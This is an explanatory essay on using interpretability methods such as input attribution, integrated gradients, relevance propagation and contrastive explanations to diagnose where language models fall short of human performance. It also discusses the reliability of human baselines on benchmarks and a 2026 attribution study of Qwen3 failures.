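# Using interpretability to find where language models fall short of people

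## Human and model scores, and what an explanation adds to them

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. It can write, answer questions and follow instructions. Researchers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and often report people's score on the same test alongside the model's. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies why a model gives a particular output. It uses explanation methods, which are procedures that report which input words, training examples or states inside the network an output depended on. When the scores show that a model does badly at something people do well, an explanation may show where the gap comes from.

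### What an explanation is for

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues argued in *Grad-CAM*, a 2017 paper on image recognition, that the purpose of an explanation depends on how the model compares with people. If the model is much weaker (their example was answering questions about pictures), an explanation should show researchers how it fails, so they know what to work on. If the model is about as good as people, the explanation should give users a justified amount of trust in it. If the model is much stronger, as in chess or Go, the explanation should help people learn from it.

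This scheme is sensible, but it puts the search for failures only at the first stage, and the paper's own results suggest that a model that matches people can still have them. Grad-CAM makes a heat map over a picture, in which the bright areas are the ones that raised the score for one class, say "dog". It computes how strongly that score responds to each of the pattern detectors in a late layer of the network. It then adds up the maps of where those detectors fired, using the responses as weights, and keeps only the positive part. With these heat maps, people with no training in the field could pick out the better of two networks even when both gave identical predictions. Selvaraju and colleagues also used the maps to find bias in a dataset.

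If two networks give the same answers on a set of pictures but one network is worse, scores on those pictures can't show which. So a model that matches human scores still needs to be checked for failures. Checking is arguably more important at that point, because people have started to rely on the model.

### Visible and hidden failure

A visible failure is a task, or a group of examples, on which a model scores clearly below people. A hidden failure is a weakness that sits behind a score as good as people's, because the test rewards the wrong way of solving it. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey from February 2026, draw nearly the same line. They separate plain poor performance from performance that looks adequate and turns out to be unstable when someone changes the question slightly. (Their second category is a bit wider, since a model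 can be unstable for reasons that have nothing to do with a badly made test.)

Some invented numbers show how a failure can stay hidden. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and some superficial cue, such as the word "not", points to the right answer on 900 of them and to the wrong answer on the other 100. A model that goes by the cue alone gets all of the 900 right and all of the 100 wrong. It scores 90%. People, who read the questions, also score 90%, but they do so on both groups: 810 out of 900 and 90 out of 100. In general

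score = c × a + (1 − c) × m

where c is the share of questions on which the cue agrees with the answer, a is the accuracy on those questions and m is the accuracy on the misleading ones. For the model this gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and for people 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9.

The model's score changes with c, the share of questions on which the cue holds, while people's score stays at 90%. When the cue holds for half the questions, the model drops to 50%, which is chance. When it holds for 95% of them, the same model scores 95% and could be reported as reading better than people.

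Anyone who splits the questions by the cue will see the weakness immediately, but only someone who already suspects the cue will split them that way. If an explanation method shows that the answers depended mostly on "not", the tester knows which split to try.

A cue like this is a shortcut. It predicts the right answer in the data at hand but is not what the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts by the data on which a decision rule works. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others overfit, so they work on the training data but fail on new data of the same kind. A shortcut works on both but fails when the test data differ systematically from the training data, where the rule the designers intended still works.

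"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" illustrates its definition of a shortcut with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when the arrangement changed, because it had learned position and ignored shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels (the moons are smaller). A test set with the same arrangement fits all three rules too, so the usual practice of splitting one dataset at random into training and test parts does not expose shortcuts.

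That definition rests on which rule was intended, and Geirhos and colleagues admit that this depends on who is judging. The network did solve the problem it was given. Animals do the same. The paper repeats an anecdote about rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. A mismatch between the intended rule and the learned one matters more in a medical system. One pneumonia classifier had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was at that hospital. It then did badly on scans from new hospitals.

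More recent and much larger models still relied on shortcuts as of mid-2025. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects 124 misleading patterns in questions about real-world images, and finds that 15 models that take both pictures and text, including the best at the time, frequently relied on them. Text also contains shortcuts, most famously in tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

### Where the human score comes from

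Both definitions of failure depend on a human score, which is often much less reliable than the model's. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) re-examines the human scores on two well-known tests of natural-language understanding (NLU): SuperGLUE, a collection of ten English tasks, and SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. At the time, the best systems beat the human score on six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks, and people ranked eighth on its leaderboard. Those systems are now outdated, but the findings about the human scores are still useful, and four of the tasks illustrate them.

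| Task | Questions people answered | How the human score came about | Hourly pay | People | Best of the top five systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 100, about 3% of the test | majority vote of 5 workers | $23.75 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 500 of 3,000 | majority vote of 5 workers | $17 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| MultiRC (questions that need several sentences) | 166, the whole test | majority vote of 4 people | unknown | 81.8 | 89.6 |
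| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 300 of 1,400 | average of 4 people | not stated | 80.0 | 77.7 |

For a BoolQ score of 89% on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100), or about 3 points, so a 95% interval extends roughly 6 points either way. The systems' 3.4-point lead could easily be due to which 100 questions were sampled.

A human baseline of 100 questions is even worse for finding failures than for comparing total scores. If a cue misleads on a tenth of the questions, the baseline includes only about ten of those, which is far too few to measure how well people do on them.

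Low pay and faulty answer keys can also distort comparisons between people and systems. On ReCoRD, another of the ten tasks, workers earned $3.60 an hour, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the large gap between people and systems there. They also found clear errors in the answer keys. One MultiRC question asks what changes the motion of an object, and the key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A careful reader has to lose a point on one of the two. A system may avoid this by learning patterns in the training examples that recur in the test, including patterns unrelated to the evidence in the passage.

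Most of these faults lower the human score, but not all. The SuperGLUE team put crowdworkers through a training round and kept only those who performed at or above the median, and a majority vote of five such people will usually beat one typical person. The human score for the first version of SQuAD came from comparing one worker's answer with the other workers' answers, while the score for the second came from a majority vote. So "the human score" might refer to a typical individual on one test and a majority vote of screened workers on another. The paper rightly concludes that the evidence did not show whether the systems or people were better.

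Declerck and colleagues asked benchmark makers to describe who the annotators were, how they trained and what they earned, and to publish each person's answers so that others can recompute the score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a later reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between the human test and the model's. It also asks developers with no human baseline to explain why. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, using the same instructions and tools as the model.

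Papers vary in how carefully they collect human scores. *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark of workplace decisions, is among the more careful. Seven workers judged each of its 1,200 scenarios, giving 8,400 decisions, which is enough to compare people and models on subsets of the scenarios. It gave the workers the same instructions as the models and included dummy scenarios to catch anyone who wasn't paying attention. *CogGym* (2026) does more to equalize conditions by building both the model's prompt and the human participants' web page from the same description of each trial.

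*TASE* (2025), a multilingual test of fine-grained language tasks, had three native speakers per language answer 200 questions and compared their accuracy with that of models on 1,000. To justify the smaller sample, it reports a significance test between people on the 200 questions and the best models on the 1,000. That test can't show whether the sample is representative, because a difference could come from the choice of questions or from a real gap between people and models. The paper also plots the correlation between scores on the sample and scores on the full set, which is the more relevant check. *CogArena* (October 2026) takes nearly all of its human baselines from earlier studies. It acknowledges that its pictures for one recognition task are probably easier than the photographs in the original study, so people would likely beat the baseline, and the models look better than they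 should.

### Where models still fell short in 2026

The survey by Song and colleagues is the broadest recent catalogue of failures, and much of it concerns things most adults find easy. Models miscount, even when they reason at length before answering. They make multiplication errors as the numbers get longer, especially in the middle digits. A model may know each of two facts but fail to combine them, or learn that A is B but fail to answer a question about B. When a prompt updates earlier information, the old version interferes with the new one far more in models than in people.

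A model's weakness can become harder to detect as its test scores improve. Early models largely failed the standard tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else believes. Later ones such as GPT-4o and o1-mini pass many of these tests but make mistakes when a researcher changes the story slightly. The survey describes the same pattern on mathematical word problems, where changing the names or numbers lowers the score even though the problem requires the same reasoning.

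Much of this evidence comes from GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3-mini, which are well behind the models of late 2026. A failure in one of them is a reason to test a current model, but it doesn't show that the current model fails too. The survey is most useful for deciding what to test. It also proposes causes, such as how models receive text or how attention spreads over long inputs. These might still apply after the scores are out of date, though the survey draws them from many separate studies of uneven strength.

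One of the clearest gaps measured between people and models in 2026 was outside language, and it closed within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* gave official scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. In September, GPT-5.6 Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored either 62.7% or 99.9%.

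### A gap that depends on the test setup

Both figures for Astra come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published that month. They differ because of the harness, the software that presents the game to the model and passes its moves back. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it grows long. The two headline figures also come from different effort settings, but this explains little of the gap between them. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter; at low effort, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%.

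OpenAI had already found the mechanism in July, when its staff read the failed games of GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and once the record passed 175,000 characters it dropped the oldest messages too, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, since the settings are features of its own products, but later runs by ARC Prize also showed an increase.

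Whether the low score shows a failure of the model depends partly on whether the test conditions were fair. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it treats all developers' models alike, and because it thinks a truly general system should manage under those conditions. That is fair for comparing models with each other, but it seems less fair for comparing a model with people, since the human players kept their memory between moves. A third setup gave Astra an advantage over the human players by letting it write and run its own code, which they could not do. ARC Prize treats those results as belonging to the model and its tools together.

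ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of moves, counting only people who finished that level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on this scale. If that is roughly right, 62.7% may already be more than a typical person gets, although the estimate covers the public games and Astra's score comes from a separate, semi-private set. Whether Astra's lower result is a visible failure therefore depends on which people it is compared with.

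TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news stories, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

### Tokens, logits and layers

OpenAI could find the cause of those low scores from the game records and the harness, without examining the network's internals. Explaining many other failures requires examining the internals, and the methods for doing so refer to the parts of the model.

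Before a language model processes a text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. (This is one suspected cause of the trouble with counting letters. A word that arrives as two tokens does not arrive as a row of letters.)

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Within a layer, attention first moves information between positions, so the vector at "it" can gain information from the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP block then transforms the vector at each position separately.

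After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Only differences between logits affect the tokens' probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and one whose logit is 5 higher is about 148 times as probable. Many explanation methods therefore work with logits. When a model gives a wrong answer, the wrong token's logit is higher than the right one's, and researchers can look for what made it higher.

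### Kinds of explanation

In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) sort interpretability methods by the information they give a person, and illustrate them with film reviews. For the review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", their example model assigns a probability of only 0.18 to the correct label, negative.

Several methods can help investigate that error. Input attribution gives each token a number for how much it pushed the model towards or away from its answer, and might show that "handsome" outweighed "unfulfilling". An influence function estimates how the prediction would change if one training example had more or less weight, and could point to gushing reviews that contain "handsome". A counterfactual is an altered review that flips the model's answer. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a fact in the model's internal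 vectors, such as whether the model registered the "but" as a contrast.

Unlike the other methods, a probe tests what a model encodes rather than why it made a prediction. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, separate research on these two questions and warn against conflating them. Language models encode a verb's tense, for example, even when the task has no use for it. Finding the contrast with a probe therefore does not show that the model's verdict depended on it.

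Madsen and colleagues also note that a more abstract explanation, such as a sentence in plain English, is usually easier to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less well.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computed, and plausible if it convinces its reader. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extreme cases. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but no use to anyone. If we instead asked people which words they would rely on and presented their list as the explanation of the model, everyone would find it convincing, even though it would have nothing to do with the model.

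The difference matters for finding failures because a plausible explanation can hide them. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to put very little attention on "he" and "she" while still using gender to make its predictions. The model looked unbiased to a user who took the attention weights as the explanation.

When an explanation looks odd, the fault may be in the model or in the method, and the explanation alone doesn't show which. Suppose that, according to an explanation, a model judges film reviews mainly by words like "the" and "a". The model may really do this because of some accident in its training data, in which case the method has found a shortcut. Or the model may go by "awesome" and "great", as it should, and the method is wrong. Lyu and colleagues add that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of faithfulness or a way to measure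 it, and that existing measures often give inconsistent results. One way around this is to plant a known flaw in a model and see whether the method finds it.

*On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) gives reasons not to rely on comparing a model's explanation with a person's. People can often label an example correctly without being able to say how they did it, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that people's reports about their own mental processes can be badly wrong. Even good explanations leave out most of the steps. Explanations also depend on the wording of the request. One research team asked annotators for the most important words in a film review, while another asked for all the words that reflect the sentiment. People will also give reasons for an incorrect label. So when an attribution method highlights the same words as a human annotator, that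 is evidence that the explanation is plausible, but neither the model nor the annotator necessarily relied on those words.

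## Which words of the input drove the wrong answer

Suppose a model that sorts film reviews reads "not a good film" and answers "positive". With invented numbers, an input attribution for that answer might look like this:

| Word | Contribution to "positive" over "negative" |
|---|---|
| not | −0.4 |
| a | 0.0 |
| good | +2.1 |
| film | +0.1 |
| Total | +1.8 |

The total is the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative". A total of 1.8 means odds of e^1.8, or about 6 to 1, in favour of the wrong answer. Almost all of the 1.8 comes from "good". The word "not" lowered the total by only 0.4 and needed to lower it by more than 2.2 to reverse the answer, so the diagnosis is that the model gives "not" too little weight.

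Anyone can test this attribution by deleting the word. If "not" contributed −0.4, then "a good film" should get a difference of about 2.2, or odds of 9 to 1. If the odds are 50 to 1 instead, "not" had a much larger effect than the attribution indicated, and the diagnosis is wrong.

Calling a word underweighted also takes knowledge that isn't in the table. The numbers show how much "not" counted, but a reader has to know English to see that it should have counted for more than "good".

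### How the methods get their numbers

The most direct method is to delete each word in turn and see how much the output changes:

contribution of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Here f is the model's score for the answer it originally gave. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) defines a word's importance this way, using the probability of the answer as the score. The method needs an extra run of the model for every word, which is slow for long texts. Deleting a word can also make the sentence ungrammatical, which may itself change the score.

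Gradient times input is a cheaper approximation. The gradient tells us how fast the score would change if we nudged each number in a word's vector. Multiplying each of these rates by the corresponding number in the vector, and adding up the products, gives an estimate of the word's contribution:

contribution of word i = Σₖ xᵢₖ × ∂f/∂xᵢₖ

where xᵢₖ is the k-th number in the vector of word i. One run forwards and one backwards through the network gives the estimate for every word at once. In their experiments, Feng and colleagues found that it selected the same words for removal as actually deleting them.

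A gradient only describes how the output changes very close to the actual input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the function is flat, so its gradient is zero and x gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. Something similar can happen when a model already gives its answer a probability near 1.

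Their solution, integrated gradients, takes the average gradient along a straight line from an uninformative input, the baseline, to the actual one:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In this formula, x is the actual input, x′ is the baseline, F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the full rise in the output. The contributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 points along the line, and the user can check that the contributions add up to this difference.

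The baseline is harder to justify for text than for images. A black image is a natural blank input for an image network, but the vectors of zeros that Sundararajan and colleagues use for text don't correspond to any actual text. They argue that zeros still work because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. The method did find a plausible flaw in one of their own models, which classified questions by the type of answer they needed. The model used the name "charles" as a sign that the answer should be yes or no.

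Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this down to the input. In the simplest version, each unit's share is proportional to what it contributed to the unit above. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and received 3 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get 6 and 2. Steps in a transformer that aren't simple sums, such as attention, need their own rules. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses AttnLRP, a version for transformers that takes a single, slightly modified backward pass.

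Sundararajan and colleagues object that this kind of method depends on how a network arranges its calculation, so two networks that give identical outputs for every input can receive different attributions. This seems like a defect if the aim is to find out which words the answer depended on, but it matters less if the aim is to find out how one particular network reached its answer.

All these methods simplify by scoring each word's contribution separately. The word "not" works mainly by changing what "good" means, and a single number for each word can't represent that. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address such interactions.

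### Why this word and not that one

Unlike the film-review model, which chooses between two answers, a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so the question "why did it predict this word?" is too vague. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, predicts "barking". Yin and Neubig (2022) found in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* that gradient times input usually gives most of the credit to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word explains the "-ing" ending, but not why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking".

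A contrastive explanation asks why the model chose one token instead of another. It splits up the difference between the two logits:

contribution to the choice = contribution to the chosen token's logit − contribution to the other token's logit

To explain an error, a researcher subtracts the logit of the right token from the logit of the wrong one, as in the film review. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. The input word that stands out therefore depends on the token used for comparison, such as "dog" when the other token is "crying" and "stop" when it is "walking". The same subtraction works with deletion, gradients and relevance propagation, and *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) applies it to a method that tracks each token's contribution through the layers.

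People's explanations also take this form. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) gives the example of a letter to a woman travelling with her children. If asked why they are coming by train and not on foot, we might point out that the writer plans to meet them at the station.

Yin and Neubig tested contrastive explanations on sentence pairs where a grammar rule determines which word matters. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". Contrastive explanations picked out the deciding word better than ordinary ones, which sometimes did no better than random numbers. The advantage was usually larger when the deciding word was further from the prediction. Agreeing with the grammar rule makes the explanations plausible, but they may not reflect how the model actually made its prediction.

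They also ran a user study in which ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The model was right in half of the examples. Students guessed correctly 61.4% of the time without an explanation and 65.6% with contrastive gradient times input. On the examples GPT-2 got wrong, which are the ones a diagnosis is meant to explain, these figures fell to 48.3% and 52.3%, both close to chance.

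### Models that ignored most of the question

Attributions can still be useful if they help a tester decide what to try. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues applied integrated gradients to three question-answering models and used the results to build attacks.

One of the models answered questions about pictures with 61.1% accuracy. It correctly answered "very" when asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?", but the attributions gave weight to only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks". So Mudrakarta and colleagues changed the other words, and the model still answered "very" when asked how spherical the bricks were, or how fast the bricks were speaking. When the researchers replaced the subject of a question with an unrelated noun that usually got little attribution, such as "tweet" or "jumper", the model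 kept its answer on 75.6% of the questions it had originally got right.

They also deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, and the model kept more than half of its accuracy. Much of that remaining accuracy didn't depend on "color", because the model kept 44.3% of its original accuracy with an empty question, which is about 27% correct. Getting 27% correct with no question is also a sign that the test rewards guessing from the picture.

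The attacks are stronger evidence. The attributions indicated that the model relied on generic words such as "what" and "many", so Mudrakarta and colleagues put phrases made of such words in front of the questions, without changing what the questions meant. "In not many words" reduced accuracy to 32.5%. Accuracy was 19% when a question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly with each of three such phrases. With three control phrases whose words had low attributions, such as "tell me" and "answer this", accuracy was 46.9%. This was still 14 points below the original, so adding an unfamiliar opening did some harm even when its words had low attributions. The much larger drop with the high-attribution phrases suggests that the model did rely on the words the attributions identified.

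Mudrakarta and colleagues found the same thing in a model that answered questions about tables. Four phrases built from its trigger words cut accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, and two of those phrases alone cut it to 5.6%. Two control phrases lowered it only to 27.1%.

When asked which nation earned the most gold medals, the table model picked the first row, which was right only because the table happened to be in order of rank. Its accuracy on altered versions of the tables was 23%.

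The third model answered questions about a passage. Earlier researchers had tried to fool such models by adding misleading sentences to passages, and Mudrakarta and colleagues used attributions to predict which of these attacks would fail. Out of 1,000 attacks, 492 failed. The failure rate was 63% when the added sentence left out a noun or adjective that the model had relied on, and 40% otherwise. The attributions therefore helped predict failure, but were far from accurate enough to identify which individual attacks would work.

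These small, specialised models predate general-purpose chatbots, and the numbers don't measure how current models perform. The method has lasted better. It uses an attribution to choose an attack, then compares that attack with one that should be weaker according to the attribution. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020) used integrated gradients in a similar way to write simple questions about pictures that models got wrong. That work was done with blind users in mind.

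### Removing words until the answer changes

Mudrakarta and colleagues mostly started from the words with high attributions, while Feng and colleagues started from the least important ones. Feng's procedure, input reduction, removes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the rest, and repeats as long as the model's answer stays the same. If the scores do measure importance, the words left at the end should be the ones that matter.

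Often the remaining words made no sense. One passage said that the inventor Nikola Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on his Colorado Springs experiments. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, questions about passages (from SQuAD) shrank to 2.3 words, and so did questions about pictures. Feng and colleagues then gave the shortened questions to people:

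| Task | People, full question | People, shortened question |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Questions about a picture | 76.1 | 40.6 |

The model was equally accurate on the original and shortened questions, because the procedure stops removing words before the answer changes. The shortened questions therefore create a gap between people and models in an unusual direction, with the model doing better than the remaining words should allow.

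One passage said where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practised. In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", "Broncos" had the lowest importance score, so it was removed first. Without it, nobody could know which team the question was about, but the model's answer and confidence hardly changed. Feng and colleagues blame the model and think the importance score correctly exposed the problem. That seems right to me, although replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would have been a sharper test, since the right answer would then be different.

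Other cases count against the methods. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, removing a single minor word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. Deleting one word at a time can also miss a problem that appears only after several words are removed.

Feng and colleagues explain the results mainly by overconfidence. Nobody had trained these models to be unsure when a question made no sense, so they gave confident answers to fragments unlike anything in their training data. The result with "did" alone therefore doesn't show that the model read only that word when it answered the original Tesla question. The test with only the word "color" has the same weakness.

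To reduce the problem, Feng and colleagues trained the models further, rewarding them for being uncertain on the shortened inputs. Accuracy on normal passage questions barely changed (77.4% before and 78.0% after). The shortened questions grew to an average of 5.0 words, and the Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?". People's score on the shortened passage questions rose to 51.6. Training on randomly shortened questions did not help, so it mattered which words were removed.

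### Failures on standard benchmarks

Most of these experiments used short inputs and older models. Tan and colleagues wanted to know whether attribution helps with the failures that turn up on standard benchmarks. They collected 926 failures of small models from Qwen3, a family of models whose weights are public:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Model | Failures | Average tokens in the input | Share usable |
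|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 54 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | long tasks with tools | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 12,374 | 17.0% |
| MATH | mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 116 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | programming | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 169 | 19.6% |

Tan and colleagues also ran Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on the IFEval failures. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns during training.

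A contrastive explanation needs a wrong token and a right one to compare it with, but a failed answer can be hundreds of tokens long. Tan and colleagues looked for the first token where the answer went wrong. Four large language models each proposed one, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two models chose the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, and came within three tokens of each other in 87% to 89%. Both rates are far above chance. But the explanation is about one exact token, so being three tokens off could mean explaining a different choice.

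They then looked for an alternative among the ten tokens that the model ranked highest at that point. If none was suitable, they tried the top ten from a larger Qwen3 model, and if that also failed, they chose one by hand. Replacing the wrong token with the alternative had to correct the answer. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the alternative's by more than 1, so that rounding errors couldn't explain the preference.

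Only about a fifth of the failures passed, or roughly 196 when calculated from the reported percentages. The exact number is unclear because the percentages imply about 55 usable IFEval cases, but an appendix describes 21 as the full set. On IFEval and GAIA2, the most common reason for excluding a failure was that it had no rescuing token, which removed about two-thirds of the failures on each.

The study keeps only wrong answers that changing one token can correct, so it covers slips on tasks the model could otherwise do. When the model doesn't know how to solve a problem, no single token will correct its answer, and the study drops the case. This leaves out most failures of ability, which may well be the larger part of the gap between models and people.

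Tan and colleagues tested on 12 cases whether the choice of alternative mattered much. When they used other plausible alternatives, about 7.5 of the 10 tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same. This supports relaxing the rule, but they kept it for the main results.

### What the attributions showed

In most of the usable cases from IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the annotators could see the cause in the attributions to the input tokens. They sorted the causes into underweighting relevant tokens, overweighting irrelevant ones, or both. Underweighting was the most common cause on all four benchmarks. The only numerical breakdown covers 20 IFEval cases, of which 70% showed only underweighting, 5% only overweighting and 25% both.

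One IFEval prompt asked for a travel plan for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where " and" would have obeyed the instruction. According to the attributions, the word "commas" in the prompt did not push the model away from writing a comma, whereas in Qwen3-4B it clearly did. The film-review error was of the same kind, but the word that lacked the needed effect there was "not".

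Qwen3-0.6B overweighted one token in a programming task. The task was to write a function that lists the even digits between a and b. One example gave the larger number first, so a correct function has to start from the smaller number. Qwen3-0.6B started from a, apparently because "(a" had appeared in the first line of the function. Qwen3-8B gave that token much less weight.

When they found no clue in the input tokens, Tan and colleagues built an attribution graph, which shows how relevance flows between the vectors at each layer. One prompt told the model to repeat the request first and then give its answer with names inside double angle brackets. The model repeated the request but then wrote "First", copying the next word of the prompt, instead of opening the brackets. Both "First" and the brackets had large attributions. The graph shows where "First" pulled ahead but doesn't fully explain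 why. Support for the brackets jumped at layer 16, but "First" gained more over the later layers and ended 5.25 logits ahead.

The results on mathematics were weak, and many failures remained unexplained even with the graph. In one, the model correctly wrote that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, but then gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1. No word in the prompt accounts for that error, and explaining it probably requires tracing the calculation inside the network in finer detail.

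People sorted all these cases by eye. Before they discussed the definitions, the two annotators gave the same cause for only 38.9% of 18 IFEval cases, while two people choosing at random in the proportions 70%, 5% and 25% would agree about 55% of the time. After the discussion, they agreed on 83.3% of cases, but this covered only 24 cases from EvalPlus. The individual examples are therefore more convincing than the overall counts. An attempt to sort the graphs automatically did not produce clear types of failure either.

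### Masking the tokens that supported the error

To compare attribution methods, Tan and colleagues took 60 failures and masked tokens one at a time, starting with those each method ranked highest, until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took an average of 1.7 masked tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with another version of relevance propagation, and 3.7 with a plain gradient method. Masking eventually worked in every case with both relevance methods and in 96.7% of cases with the gradient method.

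Tan and colleagues use "fix" to mean only that the model stopped preferring the original wrong token, so it may now prefer another wrong one. Their comparison also lacks a control that masks randomly chosen tokens, which would show how easily any masking changes the model's choice. Mudrakarta and colleagues used low-attribution phrases as this kind of control, and it made a difference.

I think a bigger problem is that the test masks the tokens that supported the error, while the most common diagnosis was that the model gave too little weight to tokens that should have opposed it. In the film review, masking "good" would probably stop the model from answering "positive", but it wouldn't show whether the model had underweighted "not". To test for underweighting, one would remove "commas" from the travel prompt and see whether the model's preference for a comma stays nearly the same.

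### Larger models and later stages of training

Tan and colleagues next gave the 1.7B and 4B models the IFEval cases that Qwen3-0.6B had failed, and the larger models mostly preferred the right token. The researchers also added up the attributions over three parts of the text: the instruction (such as the ban on commas), the rest of the request, and the answer so far. The instruction did not push against the error overall in the smallest model but clearly did in the larger ones, where the other two parts also pushed against it more. Where a larger model still failed, the attributions looked almost the same as in the small one. Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models bring "genuine improvements" and do not merely exploit misleading cues.

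I don't think the evidence is strong enough for that. Relevance propagation divides up the difference between two logits. When a larger model prefers the right token, the difference becomes negative, so the contributions have to become negative too (only roughly, because AttnLRP doesn't preserve the total exactly). Much of the shift therefore reflects the larger model getting the answer right. The attributions could add information by showing which part of the text the change came from, but all three parts moved in the same direction.

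The comparison also favours the larger models, because Tan and colleagues chose cases that the smallest model got wrong. The conclusion depends on the attributions being faithful in every model compared, which researchers would need to check separately, for example by planting a known shortcut. In one of the paper's examples, a number theory problem, the average relevance across layers doesn't rise or fall steadily with model size. Positive values favour the error, and the average was 0.69 in the 0.6B model, −1.29 in the 1.7B, 0.17 in the 4B and −0.04 in the 8B.

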